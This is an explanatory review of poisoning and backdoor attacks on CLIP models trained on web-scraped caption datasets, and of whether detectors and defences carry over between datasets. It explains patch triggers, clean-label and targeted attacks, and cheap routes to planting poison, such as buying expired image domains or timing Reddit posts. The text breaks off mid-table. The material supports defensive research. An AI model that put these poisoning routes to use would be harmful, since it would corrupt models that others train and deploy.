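# Poisoning of web-scraped image-caption datasets, and whether defences carry over between them

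## Training on scraped captions, and what it means to poison them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a kind of model that links images to text. It has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Academic researchers mostly use smaller public collections, such as Conceptual Captions (CC3M, about 3 million pairs), its larger successor CC12M, and RedCaps, which comes from Reddit.

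Nobody reads these captions before training. That keeps the data cheap and lets the model learn about far more things than any hand-made list of categories would cover, but anyone who can change a few image-caption pairs can change what the model learns. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that altering about one pair in ten thousand could make CLIP misclassify images bearing a small patch. Several groups have since built defences. Whether a defence that works on one dataset also works on another depends a good deal on what "works" and "the same defence" mean.

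### How CLIP learns from pairs

Training goes batch by batch. A batch of N pairs yields N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and so N × N possible matches between an image and a caption, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

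$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_k, z^t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)}
$$

where $z^x_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image, $z^t_k$ is the embedding of the k-th caption, and sim is their cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a small positive number, which training also adjusts; the smaller it is, the more a slight difference in similarity counts. Each fraction is a share between 0 and 1. In the left-hand sum it is the share that an image gives to its own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand sum does the same from the caption's side.

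Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and τ = 0.1:

| | "bananas on a market stall" | "a dog on a beach" | "an old stone church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of bananas | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Photo of a church | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For the banana photo, dividing by τ gives 3, 1 and 0.5, and the exponentials of these are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6. Its own caption's share of the total is 20.1 out of 24.5, or 0.82, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, 0.20. For the dog and church photos, the correct captions get shares of 0.63 and 0.67, so the losses are 0.46 and 0.41. Down the columns, the three captions' own photos get shares of 0.84, 0.69 and 0.55, with losses of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.60. The overall loss is the average of these six losses, about 0.37. An untrained model that gave every pair the same similarity would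 have a loss of log 3, or 1.10. The church caption has the largest loss because the dog photo is fairly close to it, and the next training step will push those two apart.

Real batches are much bigger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time; Carlini and Terzis used 1,024 on CC3M.

CLIP is trained without a list of categories but can still sort images into them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a dog", and the model assigns the image to the most similar caption. If a test photo scores 0.27 against the dog caption and 0.14 against the banana caption, the model classifies it as "dog". On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the template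 "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. The other common use of CLIP is the linear probe, a simple classifier that the user trains on CLIP's embeddings of labelled images.

In both uses, the categories are chosen after training, so the attacker can't control them. In ordinary image classification an attacker can directly give an image a false label, but with CLIP, as Carlini and Terzis point out, the attacker can only try to move the image's embedding and hope that a classifier someone builds later misclassifies it.

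### Patches and bananas

Suppose someone puts the same small checkerboard patch on a few hundred assorted photos (dogs, churches, cars) and gives each a caption about bananas. Each photo and its caption form a poisoned pair, meaning one that someone has altered or inserted to change what the trained model does. The patch is the trigger and "banana" is the target. Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel patch on 224 × 224 images, less than 1% of the area. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reused the patch and chose "banana" because it is an ImageNet category and appears often in CC3M captions.

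The loss is calculated the same way for poisoned and clean pairs. If the dog photo in the earlier batch of three carries the patch and a banana caption, with a similarity of only 0.10 between them, the share assigned to the photo's own caption drops from 0.63 to 0.27, and the loss rises from 0.46 to 1.29. Training reduces that loss in the usual way, by moving the photo and the banana caption closer together. If this happens often enough across photos that share nothing except the patch, the model learns to associate the patch with bananas. With this backdoor, it classifies almost any patched image as a banana but behaves normally when the patch is absent.

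Besides patches, Huang and colleagues tested other triggers, including a colour-shifting photo filter, a faint picture blended over the whole image, a periodic signal pattern and a slight warping. They also tested using several triggers in one dataset.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions unchanged. Each caption still matches its image, so a defence that looks for mismatches has little to detect.

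In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image, such as a photo of a dog, and inserts it into the dataset many times with different banana captions, so that the model classifies that photo as a banana. The attack uses no trigger, and other photos of dogs, with or without a trigger patch, should be unaffected.

The poisoning rate is the share of pairs that are poisoned, so 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million is a rate of 0.01%. The rates in this literature are so low that counts are easier to grasp. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the CC3M pairs because many links no longer worked, so their poisoning rate of 0.01% is about 230 pairs. Their clean-label attack used 0.07%, or about 1,600 pairs.

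### Who can do what

Most work on poisoned training data uses the same threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and defender each know and control. The attacker can alter some of the data but not the training process. The defender controls the training but, in Huang and colleagues' version, does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target, or which pairs are poisoned. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) assume an attacker who also knows the model's structure, the training algorithm and its settings, but still cannot interfere with training. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) also uses the common threat model and extends it to the smaller datasets used to fine-tune a finished model.

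Other researchers study stronger attackers. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the resulting model. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), the attacker is a company that adapts a model for a customer, and the defender examines the delivered model with about 1,000 unlabelled images. This examination can reveal a backdoor in the model, but it does not identify which pairs to remove from a dataset.

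The defender has no confirmed poisoned pairs on which to tune a detector, so the detector's settings must come from elsewhere, often from experiments on a different dataset.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target. If the target is "banana" and the model classifies 950 of 1,000 triggered photos as bananas, the ASR is 95%. Each targeted poisoning attack concerns a single image and either works or fails, so success has to be counted differently. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction that misclassified the chosen image. Yang and colleagues used 16 target images, so each image accounts for 6.25 percentage points. The 93.75% they report for an undefended model means 15 of the 16 attacks succeeded, and a fall from 6.25% to zero is a difference of one image.

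Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. Huang and colleagues get roughly 17% on ImageNet from CLIP models trained on CC3M, far below the 76.2% from training on 400 million pairs. Clean accuracy and ASR need reading together, because a ruined model also has a low ASR. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and adds some 3,000 experiments of its own, found that several defences left ImageNet classifiers with clean accuracy near zero.

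ASR and clean accuracy describe a trained model, so a detector, which gives every pair a suspicion score before any are deleted, needs other measures. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean pairs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average. If the AUC is below 50%, the detector ranks clean pairs as more suspicious than poisoned ones, and a defender who trusts it will delete the wrong data.

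The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% recall is the share of clean pairs that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. If a dataset has 100 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, and the detector flags 200 clean pairs at the threshold that catches 95 poisoned ones, its FPR is 2%.

When poisoned pairs are this rare, a detector with a high AUC can still flag many more clean pairs than poisoned ones. One of the detectors that Huang and colleagues tested scores an image by how isolated its embedding is. Against the patch backdoor on CC3M, it has an AUC of 99.86% and an FPR of 0.25%, which in 2.3 million pairs means about 5,700 clean pairs flagged and about 220 poisoned ones caught. Against the clean-label attack, its AUC is still 97.10%, but its FPR rises to 11.23%, or roughly 258,000 clean pairs.

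Huang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the AUC as their main measure. They argue that nobody can set a threshold at exactly 95% recall in practice, which is true, since that would require knowing which pairs are poisoned. But a defender still has to choose a threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't show how many errors the chosen threshold will produce.

### Three senses of carrying over

When researchers write that a defence generalises across datasets, they may mean any of three rather different things.

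In the weakest sense, a defence carries over if the method can be re-run on another dataset. Huang and colleagues report results on CC12M and RedCaps and call them consistent with those on CC3M. They train a CLIP model on each poisoned dataset and then score the images with that same model. It is useful to know that this procedure carries over, but the results do not show that a cut-off score chosen on CC3M would suit RedCaps, or that a model trained on one dataset could judge the other's image-caption pairs.

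A stronger claim is that a defence's settings carry over, meaning that thresholds or other parameters chosen on one dataset are used unchanged on the next. SafeCLIP, the training method of Yang and colleagues, comes close to this. It uses the same parameters on CC3M, a million-pair sample of CC3M, and two smaller captioned collections, COCO and Visual Genome. One of the parameters is a threshold of 0.9 on the estimated probability that a pair is safe. However, Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 after comparing several values on the million-pair sample, COCO and Visual Genome. Only the full CC3M was left out of that comparison, and the sample came from it. SafeCLIP also estimates the probability with a statistical model fitted afresh to each dataset, so the similarity that corresponds to 0.9 can differ between datasets.

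In the strongest sense of carrying over, a scoring model trained on one dataset judges the pairs of another. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), for example, a separately pre-trained CLIP measures the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between image and caption in Flickr-PASCAL, a small captioned dataset. Clean pairs cluster around 0.75 and poisoned ones around 0.85, and a threshold of 0.80 removes enough of the poison to defeat the attack. That threshold may not suit another dataset. The proposal is for the trainer to find a new one by hand-labelling a random sample, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 pairs would contain one poisoned pair on average. Yang and colleagues also object that the right threshold varies with the type of attack and is hard to work out in advance.

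There is some evidence that defences that can be re-run on a new dataset often fail there with their original settings. Abad and colleagues ran published defences with their default settings on three image-classification datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The remaining ASR varied widely between datasets, and most of the defences did not protect reliably outside the conditions of their original papers. Three looked steady across datasets, but two of those reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to about zero, and the third failed there altogether. These were ordinary classifiers, not CLIP models, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the settings untuned probably made several defences look worse than they are. However, a defender with no poisoned pairs to tune on may have only untuned settings available.

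## How the datasets are collected, and where outsiders can change them

CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps are lists of image addresses, each with a caption. Google's software selected the pairs in CC3M and CC12M from ordinary web pages, while RedCaps consists of posts that Reddit users wrote for one another. The captions in RedCaps therefore read differently from those in the other two, and an outsider needs a different method to change some of its pairs.

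### CC3M: captions from alt text

Alt text is a short description that a web page's author can attach to an image, mainly for people who can't see it. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) started from about a billion English web pages with over 5 billion images and used software to select which image-text pairs to keep.

The software first filtered on the image alone. It kept JPEG files with both sides longer than 400 pixels and a long side at most twice the short one, and dropped any that set off a pornography or profanity detector. This removed more than 65% of the candidates. The text filter was much stricter and let only about 3% through. A caption needed a noun, a preposition and a determiner (a word like "a" or "the"), had to start with a capital letter, and could not contain words that are very rare in English Wikipedia. The filter also dropped captions with too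 many nouns or too much repetition, since these tend to be search-engine keywords.

Next, an image classifier gave each image usually 5 to 20 labels, and the software discarded the pair if no word in the caption matched any of them. This check removed about 60% of the pairs that had passed the earlier filters.

In the last step, the software replaced names in the captions with general terms and deleted dates and places, because a model can't learn such details from pixels. A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival." The software then kept only pairs in which everything mentioned, such as "actor" or "dog", occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This left 3,318,333 training pairs, or roughly one for every 1,500 images at the start. In a sample of about 4,000 captions from the separate test set,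 a majority of three human raters judged 90.3% good.

The check of image against text matters most for poisoning. A patched photo of a dog with a caption about bananas would probably have failed it, because a classifier is unlikely to label a dog as a banana. But Google ran this check only once, when it built the dataset. Someone who downloads the images years later uses the list of pairs that passed then, and some of the images might no longer pass.

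### CC12M: the same method with looser filters

CC3M was meant for training models that write captions, which need clean examples. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) wanted data for general pre-training and thought Google had discarded many useful pairs. They kept the filter that checks the image against the text, but relaxed those that check only the image or only the text. The long side of an image could be up to 2.5 times the short side. Captions could have 3 to 256 words, and no longer needed to contain a preposition or follow the capitalization rules.

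They also stopped rewriting captions, except that the software replaced people's names with a placeholder for privacy. This affected about a quarter of the captions. Places, brands and dates stayed in. The average caption is about 20 words long, compared with 10 in CC3M, and many are more like strings of tags than sentences.

The result was 12,423,374 pairs. Two raters judged 76.6% of a sample of 100 captions to be a good fit, compared with 90.3% for CC3M. Looser filters would be expected to cause a drop, but its size is uncertain because the sample was small and the rating scale was different.

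CC12M also covers many more unusual things than CC3M. The word "mangosteen" occurs 212 times in CC12M but never in CC3M, and "jellyfish" occurs 2,901 times in CC12M, compared with 456 in CC3M. This matters for an attacker who can replace images but not captions, and who therefore depends on the existing captions.

### RedCaps: captions from Reddit posts

Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) argued in *RedCaps* that alt text is a poor source of captions because website authors treat it as an afterthought. People who post a photo on Reddit want others to look at it and read the title. Desai and colleagues therefore selected data mostly by choosing subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). They picked 350 by hand, favouring those with photographs and descriptive titles, and avoiding those devoted to pictures of people.

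Desai and colleagues downloaded image posts from 2008 to 2020 from these subreddits, waiting at least six months after each post so that its votes could settle. They kept only images hosted on Reddit, Imgur or Flickr, and removed posts that had fewer than two upvotes or were marked as unsuitable for work. Each caption is the post's title in lower case, without emojis, usernames or anything in brackets, where people tend to put camera details. This cleaning left about 12,000 captions empty, but they kept them because the subreddit's name still gives some information about the image.

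This gave 13.4 million pairs. Automatic filters for faces, sexual images and offensive words cut the number to 12,011,111. The face filter removed 1.2 million images, but in a checked sample of these, only about a third really showed a face. The rest were mostly statues, animals and masked faces.

Nobody checked whether the captions in RedCaps fit their images. One genuine pair is a photo of a Shiba dog with the caption "mlem!". RedCaps also has a much larger vocabulary than CC3M, with 95,777 different words that occur at least ten times, against 21,223. A caption that seems barely related to its image is therefore weaker evidence of tampering in RedCaps than in CC3M.

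The table also lists two other collections common in this literature. LAION-400M is a much larger web dataset, filtered with CLIP itself. YFCC15M is the subset of YFCC100M's 100 million Flickr photos and videos that has English titles or descriptions.

| Dataset | Source of image and caption | Check of image against caption | Changes to captions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Web pages, alt text | Classifier labels must overlap with the caption | Names generalised; dates and places removed | 3.3 million |
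| CC12M | Web pages, alt text | Same as CC3M | People's names replaced | 12.4 million |
| RedCaps | Reddit posts, titles | None | Light cleaning | 12.0 million |
| LAION-400M | Web pages, text from the page's code | Similarity according to CLIP | – | 408 million |
| YFCC15M | Flickr, users' titles and descriptions | None | – | About 15 million |

### A fixed list of changeable images

According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the CC3M training set consists of pairs of an image URL and a caption, so anyone training on it has to download the images from the original websites. CC12M, RedCaps and LAION work the same way. Distributing URLs avoids the expense of storing billions of images and the copyright and privacy problems of redistributing other people's photos. Desai and colleagues see another advantage, since a photo that a user deletes from Reddit also disappears from later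 downloads of RedCaps.

The curator and the downloader may not see the same image. Suppose Google's software found a photo of a fruit stall at some URL in 2018 and stored the caption. If a different image is at that URL in 2026, a researcher who downloads the dataset then gets the new image with the old caption. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the deliberate use of this mismatch split-view poisoning.

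An attacker who works this way controls only the image. The caption is already in the published list, so editing the alt text on the website no longer has any effect. Most experiments assume a stronger attacker, who can also write any caption.

### What expired domains cost

The simplest way to gain control of an old image address is to buy its domain name. Domain names are leased, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and choose what the server sends back. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset could be changed this way.

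The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering it for sale. They excluded names held by speculators, because buying those is slow and expensive. They then calculated what share of the images someone could control by spending $1,000 on domains, buying those that cost least per image first.

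The percentages below are theirs, and the numbers of images follow from the sizes of the datasets.

| Dataset | Images on expired domains | Images available for $1,000 | Images that make up 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 1.04% (about 35,000) | At least 0.08% (about 2,700) | 332 |
| CC12M | 1.19% (about 148,000) | At least 0.12% (about 15,000) | 1,242 |
| LAION-400M | 0.71% (about 2.9 million) | At least 0.05% (about 204,000) | 40,800 |

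A poisoning rate of 0.01% is enough for the patch backdoor, and $1,000 would pay for eight times that rate in CC3M and twelve times in CC12M. Carlini and colleagues estimate that poisoning 0.01% of any dataset they studied would cost less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. Huang and colleagues later misreported this figure as $10.

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, although CC12M is three years newer than CC3M and slightly worse off. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, another large web collection, on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

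The $60 figure is the price of images with any caption, but an attacker normally wants captions that mention a particular target. If occurrences of "jellyfish" are spread over domains like everything else, only about five of the 456 in CC3M are on expired domains, and about 35 of those in CC12M. An attacker would find more captions for a common word, but for most targets would run out of suitable captions in CC3M long before running out of money.

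Fixed captions constrain an attacker much less in a larger dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked for captions in LAION-400M that suited a chosen target and whose images a buyer could control for $1,000 in total. To test targeted poisoning, they replaced 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy and trained a CLIP model on it. For ten ImageNet categories, the model misclassified the chosen image as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Carlini and colleagues did not run these tests on CC3M or CC12M, which have far fewer captions to choose from.

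The attack also affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To check whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false image. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and little else. By this strict measure, at least 29 people or groups a month were downloading CC3M, four years after its release.

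### Had anyone done it already?

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this method. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. For CC3M, they still had the original images for comparison and examined every domain that had hosted more than ten of them.

One domain met the criteria, and its new owner was a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to an image file, found two more domains, but their original owners had let the registrations lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images. The researchers found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand domains, and about 183 million of the dataset's 408 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022.

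This is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought large domains to poison CC3M before 2022, but weaker evidence that nobody had used many small ones. CC12M's images come from more than 100,000 domains. Over half of these may have contributed ten images or fewer, and a search with the same cut-off would skip them all.

### Stored hashes and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing a single pixel changes the string completely. The curator computes the hash when collecting the image. The downloader computes it again and discards the image if the hashes differ. An attacker who buys the domain can then delete images but can't replace them.

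Six datasets, including CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M, gained SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. But three large web datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

However, images often change for innocent reasons. Websites compress them again, crop them or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with a fresh download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Keeping only the images with matching hashes would therefore lose two thirds of the dataset.

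A changed hash is also weak evidence that any single image has been poisoned. If an attacker had replaced 332 images, they would make up about one in 5,400 of the changed images, because 1.8 million had changed anyway. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when an image is only resized or compressed, so using one would keep far more of the data. But it isn't secure, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

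Hashes also protect only against changes made after the curator computed them. If a pair was already poisoned by then, its hash will still match.

### Different routes into different datasets

Buying domains works well against Conceptual Captions and LAION, whose images are spread over a huge number of small websites. It is nearly useless against RedCaps, because all of its images are on Reddit, Imgur or Flickr, and one of these companies would have to lose its domain. Carlini and colleagues did not include RedCaps in their measurements. YFCC100M's curators distribute the images themselves, so others download the same images the curators saw.

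The obvious way to poison RedCaps is to post on Reddit before the curators collect the data. The poster chooses both the image and the title, and RedCaps has no check that would reject a mismatch. Poisoning 0.01% of the dataset would take about 1,200 posts, each in one of the chosen subreddits, with at least two upvotes, and each would have to avoid removal by moderators for six months. Readers would probably object to a photo of a dog titled "banana", but they might well not object to a correctly titled photo with a small pattern in one corner, as in the clean-label attack.

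The closest thing to a measurement of this route is an estimate for Wikipedia, whose public snapshots are used in many text datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that it is easy to predict when each article will be copied. Someone could therefore vandalise an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a moderator removed it minutes later. Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected limits on accounts to keep the real number lower.

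They suggest holding articles back before publishing the snapshot so that moderators have time to act. Holding them for one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. RedCaps has had such a delay from the start, though Desai and colleagues introduced it to let the votes settle. The delay prevents attackers from gaining an advantage by timing their posts, but it works only against posts that moderators or voters recognise as bad.

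The 2008 to 2020 version of RedCaps is closed to new posts, but Desai and colleagues planned regular updates, and anyone who extends the dataset with their method opens it to new posts again. In principle, an attacker could also have got examples into CC3M before it was collected, by publishing web pages with suitable alt text. But nobody outside Google knew which pages its software would visit, and the software kept only about one image in 1,500.

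The usual experiments match these routes only loosely. In the standard patch attack, researchers write the captions themselves, often from a template such as "a photo of a banana". A buyer of expired domains couldn't write the captions, so the poisoned pairs would have ordinary, varied ones, as in the clean-label attack, but the images need not match them. Huang and colleagues suspect that varied captions made one of the detectors they tested fail on clean-label poison. If they are right, results for template captions may overstate how well a defence works against the kind of poisoning that CC3M is open to.

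### Dead links and differing copies

Addresses usually stop working without an attacker's involvement. Anyone who downloads CC3M today gets a smaller dataset than Google published, and different groups get different subsets. Huang and colleagues' copy has 2.3 million pairs, about 70% of the original. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) avoided some of the loss in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* by using copies that someone had downloaded in 2021 and stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Those copies contain 2.9 million pairs from CC3M and 10.9 million of CC12M's 12.4 million.

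Carlini and colleagues still found 2.9 million CC3M images online in 2023, as many as the copy from 2021 contains, so some of the differences between these figures probably come from how persistently each group tried to download. CC12M shrank quickly. Its curators extracted the pairs in May 2020, and the archived copy from 2021 was already missing 12% of them, the same share as for CC3M, which came out in 2018.

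The smaller size is inconvenient for studying poisoning, but not a serious problem. At a rate of 0.01%, the archived copy of CC3M would have about 290 poisoned pairs instead of 332. Accuracy on ordinary images also falls, because CLIP depends heavily on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues could not reproduce the clean accuracy of earlier work for this reason, but they did reproduce its attack success rates. They also expect that missing images won't affect their detectors' results.

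That last expectation is less certain, because a dead link does not always result in a missing image. Some servers return a picture with the words "this image is no longer available", and the download program saves it with the original caption. The CC3M images that Huang and colleagues' detector ranked as most unusual included these placeholders, along with many near-identical pictures sharing a single caption, which act as an accidental trigger. Some of what a detector flags in a clean dataset therefore comes from dead links, and how much depends on when and how someone downloaded the images.

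Two groups that both report results on "CC3M" may therefore be testing how well a detector finds poisoned pairs among rather different clean ones. A copy filtered by hashes would contain almost no placeholders, unless they were there when the curator computed the hashes. But in RedCaps, whose images come from only three hosts, a placeholder from any one of them might appear under thousands of different captions.

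A shared archive like the one Char and colleagues used removes much of this variation. It also protects users from anyone who has bought a domain since 2021, without the heavy loss of images that hash checks cause. But users have to trust whoever made the archive, and any image that had been replaced before the copy was made remains in it permanently.

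## How a small number of repeated pairs teaches a false association

Huang and colleagues planted the patch backdoor in CC3M using about 230 poisoned pairs, so few that only about one training batch in ten contained one. Over 30 epochs (passes through the whole dataset), the model was trained on poisoned pairs about 6,900 times and clean ones about 69 million times. It then classified all the patched test images as bananas.

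### Why the model learns the patch

A pair influences training more when the model matches it badly. If p is the share that an image gives to its own caption, and s is the similarity between the two, then the image's loss changes with s at the rate

$$
\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}
$$

where τ is the temperature. This is close to zero when p is close to 1, so a pair that the model already matches well has little effect. For the dog photo in the earlier batch of three, 1 − p is 0.37 with its correct caption and 0.73 with the patch and a banana caption, so the poisoned pair pushes about twice as hard as the clean one. As the model gets better at ordinary photos, their influence shrinks, but a poisoned pair keeps pushing until the model finds a way to match it.

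To match the poisoned dog photos to their banana captions, the model has to link something in the photos to bananas. Linking dogs to bananas would raise the loss on the many clean pairs that match dog photos with captions about dogs. The patch appears in no clean image, so the model can link it to bananas with almost no increase in loss on the rest of the data.

The poisoned pairs also reinforce one another, although this takes time. According to *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), the similarity between poisoned images and their captions rises more slowly early in training than it does for clean pairs. Two cat photos with captions about cats change the network's parameters in similar directions, so the model learns a category with many examples quickly. A dog photo with the patch and a caption about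 bananas has little in common with the clean pairs of either category. But the poisoned pairs share the patch, so their small changes to the parameters add up.

In a poisoned model, the trigger dominates an image's embedding. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photos with those of copies that had a faint picture blended over them. The average similarity between a photo and its copy was about 0.8 in a model trained on clean data, but about 0.2 in a model that had learned the blended picture as a trigger, so the trigger outweighed most of what the photo showed. Carlini and Terzis found the same effect by comparing different photos. Two ordinary images typically had a similarity of 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both had the patch.

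The model learns the trigger more easily when the trigger reliably predicts the caption. Carlini and Terzis found that, with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the model learned a patch that was always in the same corner but hardly learned one whose position varied. Clean-label attacks are harder because the photo already shows what the caption describes, so the model can match the two without using the patch. Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 pairs in each case and got an attack success rate of 99.94% with changed captions, but 83.58% with the clean-label attack.

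### Why the target's captions vary

The image encoder can bring a patched dog photo closer to a banana caption by moving the photo towards bananas, or the text encoder can do so by moving the caption towards dogs. Both reduce the loss, but only moving the photo gives the attacker a working backdoor, because moving only the caption leaves new images with the patch where they were.

Carlini and Terzis used many different captions for the target. The text encoder could fairly easily move the embedding of a single caption. When the captions share only the target word, it would have to change how it embeds all of them, so it is simpler for the image encoder to learn one response to one patch. Clean banana photos probably help too, because they keep the embeddings of banana captions close to those of real banana images.

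This argument is plausible, but Carlini and Terzis offer it as reasoning, not as an experimental result. The captions may not need to vary much. Bansal and colleagues used template captions such as "a photo of a banana", and their attacks still succeeded almost every time.

### The first experiments on Conceptual Captions

Carlini and Terzis experimented on CC3M and YFCC15M, using a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, as the image encoder. For targeted poisoning, they paired a random image from CC3M's validation set with captions about a random target category from ImageNet, and added between 1 and 512 of these pairs.

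Three poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough to make the model misclassify the chosen image as the attacker intended 40% of the time. A random guess among the 1,000 categories would match the attacker's choice about 0.1% of the time. The result was the same for classification by captions and for a linear probe trained on the embeddings.

A patch backdoor needs more poisoned pairs because it has to work on images that the model has never seen. Studying it also took much more compute, because one model could be used to test several targeted attacks at once but only one backdoor. Carlini and Terzis therefore trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, which took about 10,000 GPU hours in total. At a rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. In some cases the backdoor worked when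 the model classified images using captions but failed with a linear probe, and Carlini and Terzis could not explain why.

Earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers had to poison a far larger share of the training data. Carlini and Terzis put the average at 1% for clean-label attacks, and Huang and colleagues give a range of 1% to 10% for supervised learning in general. By this comparison, CLIP looks at least a hundred times as vulnerable.

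But part of the gap comes from comparing rates between datasets of very different sizes. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark for attacks on classifiers, has 50,000 training images, so 1% of it is 500 images, which is more than 300 but not a hundred times more. If the fair comparison is with clean-label attacks on CLIP, the advantage disappears, since Huang and colleagues used about 1,600 pairs. CLIP may be more vulnerable mainly because its datasets are so large and so little checked that an attacker can easily hide a few hundred pairs in them.

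### Whether the number or the share matters

If success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, an attacker who needs 230 poisoned pairs in a 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M needs about 1,200 in CC12M. If it depends on the absolute number, 230 might be enough for both datasets, and they would make up only about 0.002% of CC12M.

Carlini and Terzis tested this most directly. They varied the size of CC3M from 50,000 to 3 million pairs while keeping the number of poisoned pairs at either 75 or 300. To save computing time, they trained 8 models per setting and replaced the attack success rate with a measure of how much more similar two images become when both carry the patch, relative to the normal variation between images.

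With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size, even as the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it was just as strong up to about a million pairs but weaker at two and three million. The poisoning rate therefore made little difference once there were enough poisoned pairs, but the number needed seems to rise with dataset size. The experiment stopped at 3 million pairs, so it does not show whether 300 would be enough for 12 million.

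The number of poisoned pairs should matter partly because the model trains on each one once per epoch, however many clean pairs there are. Adding clean data doesn't reduce this exposure unless the trainer runs fewer epochs on the larger dataset to save money.

Other groups' results are harder to compare because they trained their models differently. The table shows results for patch backdoors on CC3M or samples of it, all with the same type of image encoder and no defence.

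| Source | Poisoned pairs | Dataset size | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | About 50% |
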